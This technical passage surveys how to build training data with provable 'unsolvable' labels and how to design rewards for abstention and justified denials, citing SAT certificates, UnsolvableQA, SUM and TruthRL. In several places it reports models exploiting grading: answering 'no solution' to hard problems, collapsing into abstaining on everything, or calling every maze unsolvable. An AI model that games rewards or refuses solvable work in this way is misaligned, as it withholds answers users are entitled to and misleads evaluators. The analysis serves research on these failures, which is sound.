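If the answer format includes the limit, software can compare it with the load. When Yang and Wang added the collapse factor to the requested answers, Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 15 impossible beams between them. In 11 of those replies, the model reported a collapse factor lower than the load factor in the problem, so a program comparing the two numbers could have caught the error regardless of the reported status.

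Both this and a separate question about feasibility work only if the developer knows which limit matters. If the developer doesn't know, the prompt can instruct the model to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data before it starts. In the earlier study, five Anthropic models rejected 43 of 45 impossible problems with such an instruction, compared with 18 of 45 without it. They raised no false alarms when given the instruction. However, the two sets of runs took place at different times, and Opus 5's results on these problems varied widely even with the same prompt.

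Pushing a model harder to decline can also make it reject valid problems. Yang and Wang tried a prompt that gave one point for a correct answer, zero for "cannot solve" and minus nine for a wrong answer. With this prompt, Opus 5 rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from nine, and none of the valid ones. But Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 valid beam problems.

A safer format would give each quantity its own status, with separate values for "impossible as stated", "unable to determine" and "solved after changing the problem". The last value would have let Fable 5.1 report its useful answer about the lifted beam without marking the contradictory problem as solved. Neither study tried this format, so a developer who adopts it should measure rejections, false alarms and correct answers on twins, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes.

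## Building training examples whose negative answers are proved

A problem labelled "no solution" does damage in training if it has one, because the model then learns a false denial. In mathematics, logic and parts of engineering, a developer can avoid this by generating problems that a program can settle and keeping the proof:

1. Write the problem formally, with the permitted operations, the kinds of number allowed and whether the data are exact.
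2. Run a search or solver that returns either a witness or a certificate of impossibility.
3. Check the result with a separate program.
4. Put the problem into words that state every rule in the formal version.
5. Make solvable problems the same way, and check that no superficial feature gives the impossible ones away.
6. Store the certificate with the example, so that the model can learn to give a reason as well as a verdict.

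When a solver runs out of time, it has not shown whether the problem can be solved. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes a training set of 16 kinds of logic problem, intended to have equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems, that leaves out any problem on which the solver timed out. This keeps the labels correct but also removes some of the hardest problems.

### Three small certificates

The Game of 24 asks for an expression equal to 24 that uses each of four given numbers once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With 1, 1, 1 and 1, no such expression exists. Two ones can make 0, 1 or 2. Three ones can make −1, 0, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. An expression with four ones must combine either a value made from three ones with the remaining 1, or two values made from two ones each. The largest results are 3 + 1, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, which all equal 4. (Dividing by 1/2 gives only 2.)

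This certificate depends on which operations the rules allow. With factorials, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)! = 24, so if the prompt doesn't list the permitted operations, the label "no solution" is wrong for readers who assume factorials are allowed.

The inequalities $x \ge 1$, $y \ge 1$ and $x + y \le 1$ contradict each other. Adding the first two gives $x + y \ge 2$, so a solution would require 2 to be at most 1. The certificate is a list of multipliers, one per inequality, called *Farkas coefficients*, which here are 1, 1 and 1. If the last inequality were $2x + 3y \le 4$, the multipliers 2, 3 and 1 would give $5 \le 4$. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution in the real numbers. Ruling out whole-number solutions can require other arguments. For example, $2x = 1$ has no whole-number solution, but no multipliers can show this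 because $x = 1/2$ is a real solution.

The third example comes from logic, where $a$ and $b$ can each be true or false and all four of these clauses must hold:

- $a$ or $b$
- not $a$ or $b$
- $a$ or not $b$
- not $a$ or not $b$

If one clause contains $a$ and another contains not $a$, one of those two parts must be false, so the rest of the clause containing it must be true. Inferring that the rest of at least one clause holds is called *resolution*. Resolving "$a$ or $b$" with "not $a$ or $b$" gives $b$. Resolving the other two clauses gives not $b$, and no assignment can satisfy both $b$ and not $b$.

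Each of these problems has a solvable version that differs in one place. Replacing a 1 with an 8 gives (1 + 1 + 1) × 8 = 24. Changing the last inequality to $x + y \le 2$ allows $x = y = 1$. Dropping the last clause allows both $a$ and $b$ to be true.

### Refutations that another program can check

Real problems can have thousands of clauses, so developers use a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for an assignment satisfying all of them. If it finds one, that assignment is a witness. If none exists, the solver can output a refutation, a list of new clauses that each follow from earlier ones. The list ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

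Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, refutes the same four clauses in two steps:

1. Add the clause $a$, citing "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ or not $b$". If $a$ were false, "$a$ or $b$" would force $b$ to be true, and "$a$ or not $b$" would then fail.
2. Add the empty clause, citing $a$ and the two remaining clauses. Since $a$ is true, "not $a$ or $b$" forces $b$ to be true, and "not $a$ or not $b$" then fails.

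Each step cites the clauses it needs, in order, so the checker never has to search and can be small enough to be formally proved correct. The format with these citations is called LRAT. An older format, DRAT, omits them, which makes proofs easier for solvers to write but harder to check. According to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021), DRAT has been the only format allowed in the main solver competitions since 2014.

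*Happy Ending* (2024), which used a SAT solver to prove a theorem in geometry, describes the usual procedure. The solver writes a DRAT proof, a fast but unverified tool converts it to LRAT, and a verified checker confirms the result. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, notes that the unverified tool may turn an incorrect proof into a correct one. This is harmless because the verified checker only has to establish that the final proof refutes the original clauses. Some newer solvers, such as CaDiCaL, write LRAT directly.

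The extra check is worthwhile because solvers make mistakes. Philipp found that four solvers, including the widely used z3, sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. A fifth solver produced valid proofs, but for a different problem from the one it was given. Three proof checkers also had faults.

Even a perfect certificate proves the answer only for the formal version of a problem. *SATBench* (2025) turns logical formulas into 2,100 story puzzles, and if a story left out one condition, the puzzle could have a solution even though the formula has none. Comparing two solvers can't catch this error if both work from the same formal version. For example, both of Yang and Wang's methods for calculating a beam's limit assumed the rule about its weaker section, so comparing their results could not show that the problem text left the rule out.

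Developers also have to decide what counts as a correct "no". Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, generated problems from 39 families, such as arranging queens on a chessboard, and used a solver to label them. A model that says a problem is solvable has to supply a solution that passes a check, but a "no" only has to match the label. A program that always answered "no" would score about 31% on the harder set of 329 problems, because that share is unsolvable. Three of the 12 models tested scored less than that without tools. In training, the same grading would encourage a model to answer "no" whenever a problem looked hard. Requiring a certificate with every "no" would remove that incentive, at least where a short certificate exists.

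### UnsolvableQA

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built UnsolvableQA, a dataset of puzzles and competition mathematics with 637 training problems and 899 test problems. The table shows how they established the labels of the unsolvable problems.

| Domain | Basis for the label "unsolvable" | Training problems (solvable, unsolvable) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Every possible expression | 50, 50 |
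| Routes through a network | SAT solver | 98, 98 |
| Hitori puzzles | Constraint solver and a connection check | 50, 50 |
| Mazes | Search of every reachable cell | 100, 59 |
| Competition mathematics | A language model's judgment | 50, 32 |

For the Game of 24, a program draws four to six numbers from 1 to 13 and tries every expression. Four numbers give at most 7,680 expressions (24 orders × 5 ways to place the brackets × 64 choices of operations), and six give about 31 million. The program uses exact fractions because rounding could produce a false label. For example, the only solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which comes out slightly below 24 in ordinary computer arithmetic.

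The task in the network problems is to find a route that visits every point exactly once and, in one version, returns to the start. To make an unsolvable network, the program cuts it into separate pieces or adds a dead end or a bottleneck, and a SAT solver confirms that no route exists. These defects are easy to explain, but a model could learn to look for dead ends and bottlenecks and assume that every other network has a route. The Petersen graph, a well-known network of ten points with three links each, has neither defect, yet it has no round trip that visits every point once. A training set needs impossible networks of this kind too.

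In Hitori, the player shades cells in a grid of numbers until no number appears twice among the unshaded cells of any row or column. Shaded cells must not share an edge, and the unshaded cells must stay connected. One of Peng and colleagues' unsolvable grids has a top row of 4, 2, 3, 3 and a last column of 3, 2, 2, 2. At most one of the three 2s can stay unshaded, and shaded cells can't share an edge, so the player must shade the top and bottom 2s. The corner 3 is next to the top 2, so it must stay unshaded. The player must then shade the other 3 in the top row, which cuts the corner off from the rest of the grid.

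A program generates a solvable maze, blocks a path to the exit and searches again from the start. If it still finds a route, it either discards the maze or blocks more paths. Otherwise, the list of cells it reached proves that the maze has no solution. A checker only has to confirm that the list leaves out the exit and includes every open neighbour of each listed cell. The impossible mazes look much like the solvable ones, so a model has to explore them to tell the difference.

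### Reverse construction

The competition problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Most can't be given directly to a solver, so Peng and colleagues used a method they call *reverse construction*. A reasoning model from DeepSeek first solves a problem. It then plans a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step of the solution so that it breaks a basic rule of mathematics. A language model then writes a new problem based on the plan.

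One original problem defines $N$ as the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. The solver must find the sum of the quotient and remainder when $N$ is divided by 1,000. Since $N$ is 5,694, the answer is 5 + 694 = 699. The altered version adds the condition that $N$ and this sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7. But 5,694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6, so no number meets all the conditions.

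To check each altered problem, Peng and colleagues ask a model whether it contains a contradiction. If the model doesn't find one, they show it the planned contradiction, ask again, and keep the problem if the model now judges it unsolvable. The hint could lead the model to agree even if the contradiction was lost when the problem was written. The least obvious contradictions, which could be the most useful for training, therefore have the least reliable labels. People checked the test problems but not the training problems.

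Only 32 of the 289 unsolvable training problems depend on this check, so any errors in it can't have corrupted much of the dataset. A developer who wanted thousands of such problems could favour contradictions that a program can confirm. In the example above, the program would only have to try the 9,000 four-digit numbers.

### Contradictions and missing information in SUM

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable. The problems in their dataset, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), have five kinds of defect, which call for different replies.

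| Defect | Example | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Key information deleted | A list of consecutive numbers no longer has a starting point | The answer depends on where the list starts |
| Ambiguous information | "Some positive integers" replaces the integers from 1 to 2,015 | Which integers? |
| Unrealistic conditions | A polynomial must equal both 1 and 0 at the same point | No such polynomial exists |
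| Unrelated object | The problem asks for "the previous angle" but mentions only one | There is no previous angle in the problem |
| Question deleted | The problem states facts and asks nothing | What do you want to know? |

Only unrealistic conditions can produce a contradiction, and they don't always do so, since Song and colleagues define them as conflicts with real-world logic. The other four defects leave something missing or unclear. (The angle question rests on a false premise about the text, but nothing in it is mathematically impossible.)

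Two different answers that both fit a problem prove that it lacks the information needed to choose between them. In one SUM problem, one number is erased from a list of consecutive positive integers, and the average of the rest is $35\tfrac{7}{17}$. The original says that the list starts at 1, so it must run to 69 and the erased number is 7. The altered version omits the starting number, so the list could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. The erased number therefore can't be determined, but lists that fit do exist, so "no such list exists" would be a false denial.

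SUM's labels don't make this distinction. The target reply is "I don't know" for every defect, so the dataset trains models to abstain even where they could prove that nothing satisfies the conditions. A developer who wants a model to make negative claims should separate the contradictions from the other defects and give them their own target reply.

Some labels are also wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 300 rewritten problems and judged 87% of o3-mini's properly unanswerable, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's, which were often still answerable or broken in obvious ways. The reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). At a 13% error rate, a set of 4,000 such examples would contain about 520 wrong labels, and any of those problems that still have an answer would teach the model to withhold it.

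*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower definition for its 800 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The definition covers undefined operations such as division by zero, results that don't exist, equations with no solution in the stated domain, and quantities that grow without limit. It excludes cases such as $0^0$, whose treatment depends on convention. Stating the domain matters here too, because $x^2 = -4$ has no real solution but two complex ones.

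### Shortcuts and controlled distances

A model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels. The labels in Yang and Wang's 30 engineering pairs were sound, but the researchers made each impossible beam problem by raising the load in a valid problem past the beam's collapse point. The impossible problems therefore tended to have higher loads, and a model could learn to reject high loads without calculating anything.

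The *area under the curve*, or AUC (the same measure as Wagner's AUROC), measures how strong such a clue is. For the loads, it is the share of all pairs of one impossible and one valid problem in which the impossible problem has the higher load, with ties counted as half. If the impossible beams have load factors of 1.9 and 2.2, and the valid ones 1.5 and 2.0, the impossible beam has the higher load in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and 1 means a single cut-off separates the two groups perfectly.

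For the 30 pairs, the AUC was 0.94 for the beams and 1.00 for each of the other four families. Yang and Wang reversed the comparison where the flaw lowered the stated value. An AUC this high is a more serious problem in training than in a one-off test, because a model rewarded on thousands of such problems has many chances to discover the cut-off.

Their later set avoids the clue by drawing the loads of valid and impossible beams from the same distribution. The generator chooses a load $d$ and a margin $m$, then designs a beam that collapses at about $d/(1+m)$. For a load factor of 2.0, a margin of +10% gives a beam that collapses at 1.82, which makes the problem impossible, while a margin of −10% gives a valid beam that collapses at 2.22. The load is the same in both problems, so the model has to work out the limit. In the finished set, one impossible beam has a load factor of 1.511, lower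 than the 1.737 of one valid beam. After rounding the load for printing, the generator confirms that it is still on the intended side of the limit.

In the main set and two finer ones, the AUC of the stated value was between 0.48 and 0.57. Yang and Wang also trained simple classifiers on all the stated values together, in case a combination revealed the answer. One classifier reached 0.72 on a set of disk problems, but this was not statistically significant once they allowed for the number of tests. With at most 60 problems in each test, they could have missed a weak clue. A developer with thousands of training examples can run a much more sensitive test, and should include features such as text length and, for networks, the number of dead ends.

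The redesign's drawback is that a developer can no longer compare a model's replies to two almost identical texts, because valid and impossible problems now come from separate random draws and differ in more than one number. A training set could also include some closely matched pairs, provided that the stated values don't predict the labels across the whole set. It should cover a range of margins, and problems with very small margins should state that their data are exact.

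### Things that merely do not exist

No program can prove that Tarnholt has no kite festival. The closest substitute is to filter random names as PhantomBench does. If one in 200 of the remaining names were real, about 50 of 10,000 denials would be false, a far lower error rate than SUM's.

The larger risk is that the model learns to overestimate how often unfamiliar names are fake, because nearly every unfamiliar name in such a training set is fake, whereas many that users ask about are real. Adding obscure real names helps only if the model can tell them from invented ones. The target answer for most invented names should therefore be "I don't know of one", and flat denials should be used only where a complete record would settle the question.

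A developer can also put the record in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains a document labeled as the complete list of annual festivals in a made-up town, followed by a question about when the kite festival takes place. If the list has no kite festival, the correct answer is that the town doesn't hold one, and a program can confirm this by searching the list. In a second version, the list includes the festival and its date. In a third, the document is labeled as a selection of highlights, and the correct answer is that it doesn't mention a kite festival. These examples can teach a model when an omission justifies a denial, but not what exists in the real world.

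## Rewarding justified negative answers

In reinforcement learning, the developer decides how many points each kind of reply earns. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, the model loses nothing by guessing. If "no solution" earns a point on impossible problems and loses none on solvable ones, a weak model can raise its score by answering "no solution" to hard problems.

### Scoring by a confidence target

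Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scheme, since a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way.

They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

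$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, which corresponds to a target of two-thirds.) Because the prompt states the target, one model can learn to be bold or careful on request. A developer can check this by comparing its error rates at different targets, without asking it for a probability.

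This scheme alone teaches a model to abstain but not to make negative claims. In a training set where every question has an answer, "There is no such festival" is never the correct reply. The grader either marks it wrong or treats it as "I don't know", so the model never gets a higher reward for it than for abstaining.

The same formula can cover denials if the developer adds questions about things that don't exist and counts a denial as an answer. A denial then raises the expected score when the probability that it is true exceeds $t$. In the earlier example, where a festival had a 0.3 probability of existing and a good search found nothing, the probability that it did not exist was 0.96. Denying that it existed would raise the expected score at a target of 0.9 but not at 0.99.

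### The hallucination tax

Song and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and to 8% afterwards. Some other refusal rates fell by more than 80%. The researchers call this drop in refusals the *hallucination tax*.

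They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones from SUM, their dataset of altered competition problems, and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. In each table cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics refused (%) | Unanswerable factual questions refused (%) | School problems solved (%) | Competition problems solved (%) |
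|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The loss in accuracy was mostly 5 percentage points or less. It reached 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on the competition problems in the last column, but there were only 40 of these problems. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. With half of the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

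Song and colleagues conclude from the factual questions that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so the experiment can't rule out that the models had moved toward replying "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics. A model that did this would have refused 100% of the unanswerable factual questions.

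Training a model to abstain on one subject can make it abstain on others. In one experiment, researchers finetuned a model to say "I don't know" to factual questions that it had failed 256 times in a row. The model then abstained on 91% of ordinary school mathematics problems and solved 2% of them, compared with 83% before the finetuning.

### Three values instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares that experiment with reinforcement learning in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error earns −1. This is the confidence-target scheme with $t = 0.5$. The model trained this way solved 85% of the same school problems and abstained on only 3%.

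They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the replies that score above the group's average. Suppose it answers once with "I don't know" and once with a fabrication. If everything except a correct answer earns −1, both replies get the same score and the model learns nothing. With three reward values, the abstention earns 0 and the fabrication −1, so the abstention is above the average of −0.5 and becomes more likely. In a group where most answers are correct, the abstention is below average and becomes less likely.

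The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model answers using retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining.

| Reward | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Two values (abstaining counts as wrong) | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
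| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. The other rows are consistent with the expected rewards. If abstaining earns $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when confidence is above $(1+r)/2$, which is 25%, 50% and 75% for the last three rows. Wei and colleagues recommend 0 because it gives the best "truthfulness", which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That is also the average reward when abstaining earns 0, so the measure was likely to favour 0. A developer who minds errors more than missing answers could reasonably choose 0.5.

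The choice of grader matters as much as the reward values. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The check probably marked correct answers as errors when the wording differed, which made abstaining the only safe reply. People can word a denial in even more ways than a date or a name, so a developer should either require a fixed format for denials or use a judge that recognizes different wordings.

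### How training can collapse into abstention

A three-valued reward can also teach a model to abstain on everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for a success, $c$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting $c$ from each value and dividing by $1-c$ gives 1, 0 and $-c/(1-c)$, so this is again the confidence-target scheme, with $t = c$. With $c = 0.4$, a standard training method led Qwen3-1.7B-Base to abstain on every training problem.

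The collapse happens because a weak model at first earns more reward by abstaining than by trying. As it abstains more, it produces fewer solutions that training could reinforce. Once it almost always abstains, it gets almost no training signal to start trying again, even on problems it could have learned to solve.

Arora and colleagues avoid this by changing the quantity that training maximizes. Let $p_S$ be the probability that the model succeeds on a problem and $p_E$ the probability that it makes an error. Instead of the average reward, they maximize

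$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so a small increase in $p_S$ has a large effect when success is rare. The method still needs an occasional success, because it has nothing to compare in a group of attempts that all abstain.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way with prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), wrong answers fell from 79.1% with a prompt to always attempt an answer to 8.9% with the most cautious prompt. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. However, these problems all have answers, and the reward did not distinguish "I don't know" from "this has no solution".

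### Separate rewards for "unsolvable" and "beyond my capabilities"

Peng and colleagues' method, UnsolvableRL, prompts the model to write "unsolvable" if it believes a problem has no solution, and "Beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning and likely to be wrong. The method rewards these two replies separately, using GRPO with 12 attempts at each problem in UnsolvableQA, the group's collection of solvable and unsolvable puzzles and competition problems.

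| Reply | Reward if the problem is solvable | Reward if it is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | $\lambda(\tau-\beta)$ | $\lambda(\tau-\beta)$ |

The total reward has three parts: solving a problem, detecting that it is unsolvable and admitting a limit. It doesn't penalize wrong solutions, so it doesn't discourage attempts, but it deducts half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable.

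In the third part, $\beta$ is the share of the 12 attempts that were correct, $\tau$ is a target for that share and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Suppose $\tau = 0.6$. If three attempts were correct, $\beta$ is 0.25 and the reward for giving up is $0.35\lambda$. If nine were correct, $\beta$ is 0.75 and the reward is $-0.15\lambda$. The model learns to give up on problems it usually gets wrong. Peng and colleagues raised $\tau$ steadily from 0.4 towards 1.0 over 400 training steps, but stopped training the final Qwen models after 320, when $\tau$ had reached 0.88.

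### When calling a problem unsolvable pays

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see without the option of giving up. Let $q$ be the probability, in the model's estimation, that the problem is unsolvable, and let $a$ be the probability that the model solves it if it is solvable. Trying to solve it earns $(1-q)a$ on average. Calling it unsolvable earns 1 with probability $q$ and −0.5 otherwise, or $q - 0.5(1-q)$. The second is larger when

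$$\frac{q}{1-q} > a + 0.5$$

Without the penalty, the right-hand side is $a$. For a penalty of $k$, the model should call the problem unsolvable when $q$ exceeds $(a+k)/(1+a+k)$.

| Solving skill $a$ | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.375 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

If false denials carry no penalty, a weak solver gains by denying that a problem has a solution even when it puts the chance of one at 90%. The reward then encourages it to call hard problems unsolvable. With a penalty of 0.5, it gains by denying only when it puts the chance that the problem is impossible above 0.375, so the reward still favors some denials that are more likely false than true. A penalty of 9 raises this threshold to about 0.9 whatever the model's skill, so denying depends almost entirely on the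 evidence that the problem is impossible.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless found that larger penalties did more harm than good. After 40 training steps, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 lowered Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 75.8% to 69.4% and raised its accuracy on solvable problems only from 47.0% to 47.9%. But they did not count false denials separately from other failures on solvable problems, so a model that switched from false denials to wrong solutions would score no better. These scores therefore don't show whether the larger penalty reduced false denials, which should be its main benefit.

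The derivation is also approximate, because it assumes that training maximizes the average reward. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If a group contains only wrong solutions and false denials, a penalty of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 2. The size of the penalty matters only when the group also contains responses with other rewards, such as correct solutions.

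### Results on puzzles and competition mathematics

After training, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. These are plain averages over seven test sets, six of which contain puzzles from the same generators as the training data.

| Test set | Solvable problems solved (%) | Unsolvable problems detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
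| Game of 24 | 81.0 → 94.5 | 17.0 → 99.0 |
| Round trips through a network | 37.5 → 41.1 | 57.0 → 94.5 |
| One-way routes through a network | 37.0 → 55.0 | 56.5 → 96.5 |
| Hitori | 34.5 → 63.5 | 6.5 → 94.5 |
| Easy mazes | 32.7 → 96.5 | 55.6 → 98.9 |
| Hard mazes | 13.3 → 65.8 | 64.5 → 89.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 67.9 → 69.6 | 14.8 → 40.4 |

On competition mathematics, the trained model still missed about three in five unsolvable problems. Much stronger models at the time did little or no better. Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of the solvable problems but detected only 21.2% of the unsolvable ones, and GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort detected 42.5%. Puzzles of one kind share a few kinds of contradiction, but each competition problem has its own, and the model had only 32 unsolvable examples to learn from in training. More examples might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

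The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows why a detection rate means little by itself. After training, it detected 95.2% of the unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones, and it hardly ever said that a maze was beyond its capabilities. A model that called every maze unsolvable would score 100% and 0%, so Qwen3-1.7B may have reached much of its 95.2% by calling mazes unsolvable whether or not they were.

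Two kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data gave mixed results. In the 8-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame to reach a target arrangement. Exactly half of all arrangements can't reach it, because no legal move changes whether the number of out-of-order pairs of tiles is odd or even. Qwen3-4B detected none of the unsolvable 8-puzzles before training and 15.8% afterwards, which suggests that what it learned transfers only weakly to a problem that needs a different kind of proof. On Zebra Logic, where the solver works out from clues who owns what, detection rose from 69.0% to 87.0%. The model solved only 8.8% of the solvable puzzles, however, so this result may again be weaker than it looks.

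### Training with and without unsolvable problems

Peng and colleagues also trained versions for 120 steps each, with and without the unsolvable problems and the penalty. Each cell gives the share of solvable problems solved, then the share of unsolvable problems detected.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 22.2, 68.8 | 57.7, 62.6 |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 26.5, 4.2 | 65.2, 44.4 |
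| Both kinds, no penalty | 21.6, 85.0 | 60.6, 84.8 |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 24.2, 74.2 | 62.6, 81.5 |

When every training problem was solvable, adding the penalty cut the smaller model's detection rate from 68.8% to 4.2%. The derivation predicts such a drop. If $q$ is always zero in training, answering "unsolvable" loses half a point every time, so the model learns to stop doing it. A developer who penalizes false denials must therefore include training problems where a denial is right.

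In the first row, both Qwen models detected more unsolvable problems after training only on solvable ones, which seems to contradict the hallucination tax. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did show the tax. Its accuracy rose from 15.9% to 39.6% while its detection rate fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. The full method, with longer training, raised its accuracy to 51.3% and its detection rate to 58.9%. The effect of ordinary training on detection therefore depends on the model, so a developer has to measure it.

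Peng and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed to keep a model from rejecting everything, but their results don't support this for models like these. When trained on both solvable and unsolvable problems without the penalty, Qwen3-4B solved 60.6% of the solvable ones, only two points fewer than with the penalty, and the average of its two scores was slightly higher. The prediction that a model would reject everything assumed a solver that has a success rate of 0.1 and remains unsure whether the problem is solvable. A model that can search a maze or test a few expressions often becomes nearly certain whether the problem is solvable, and the thresholds then matter much less.

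The moving target for giving up made little difference too. With $\tau$ fixed at 0.4, Qwen3-4B solved 66.1% and detected 90.6%, for an average of 78.4%, compared with 78.6% for the moving target. It gave up on 4.4% of problems with the fixed target and 6.9% with the moving one. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed target must fail once the model's accuracy passes it, because giving up then always loses points. That would follow if $\beta$ were the accuracy over many problems, but they define it separately for each group of attempts. On a hard problem it can therefore stay below 0.4 however good the model is on others.

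### Paying for the reason as well as the verdict

If the grader checks only the verdict, a correct "unsolvable" earns full marks whether the model found the contradiction, misread the problem or guessed because the network had a dead end, as unsolvable networks often do. Training then reinforces the reasoning that led to the answer, even if it was wrong and reached the right verdict by luck. Users can't check a verdict without a justification either.

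A proof checker can make part of the reward depend on the argument. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that state some facts and rules and ask whether a proposition $P$ is true, false or unknown. The model writes a case for $P$ and a case for not-$P$, each with a formal proof, and a case that the facts settle neither, then chooses an answer. One reward for the whole reply depends on the answer and its format. Each case also has its own reward, which for the first two depends partly on whether the proof checker Lean accepts the proof. Training applies each case's reward only to the passage containing that case, so a valid proof that $P$ is false can earn credit even if the model then gives the wrong answer.

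Across six benchmarks, the method beat the best alternatives by an average of 1.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model. The gain comes from both rewarding proofs and letting the system repair failed proofs up to three times when it answers a test question.

This scheme gives no proof reward for answering "unknown", but it could. A model could prove that the facts don't settle whether $P$ holds by describing two consistent situations that fit them, one where $P$ holds and one where it doesn't, and a program could check the pair. Two different lists of numbers proved in the same way that an altered competition problem didn't give enough information to determine one answer.

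Mathematical problems with short certificates allow a stricter rule. For example, a model that calls a set of inequalities unsolvable could have to supply the multipliers that produce the contradiction. No valid multipliers exist for a solvable set, so a guess can't earn the reward. But this also makes denying harder. Suppose a correct denial earns 1 only with a valid certificate, a false denial still costs 0.5, and the model can write a certificate for a share $b$ of unsolvable problems. Denying then pays more than trying to solve the problem when

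$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{a+0.5}{b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, the threshold on $q$ is 0.375, as before. With $b = 0.2$, it is 0.75, so a model that can rarely write a certificate would keep attempting problems it believes are probably impossible. A developer could give half a point for a correct denial and the other half for the certificate, then adjust the split as the model improves. None of these studies tested such a split.

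When no program can check the reason, another model has to judge it, and the evidence that this works is weaker. Wei and colleagues had a judge score the quality of the model's reasoning and added that score to the reward in three ways. None improved truthfulness, which fell from 37.2% to between 35.6% and 37.0%, although one raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1. However, they rewarded good reasoning in general rather than naming the right flaw. Yang and Wang asked models to name the flaw, but only in the prompt, and three of their four models then solved fewer valid problems. Developers who train models to name flaws should check for the same loss.

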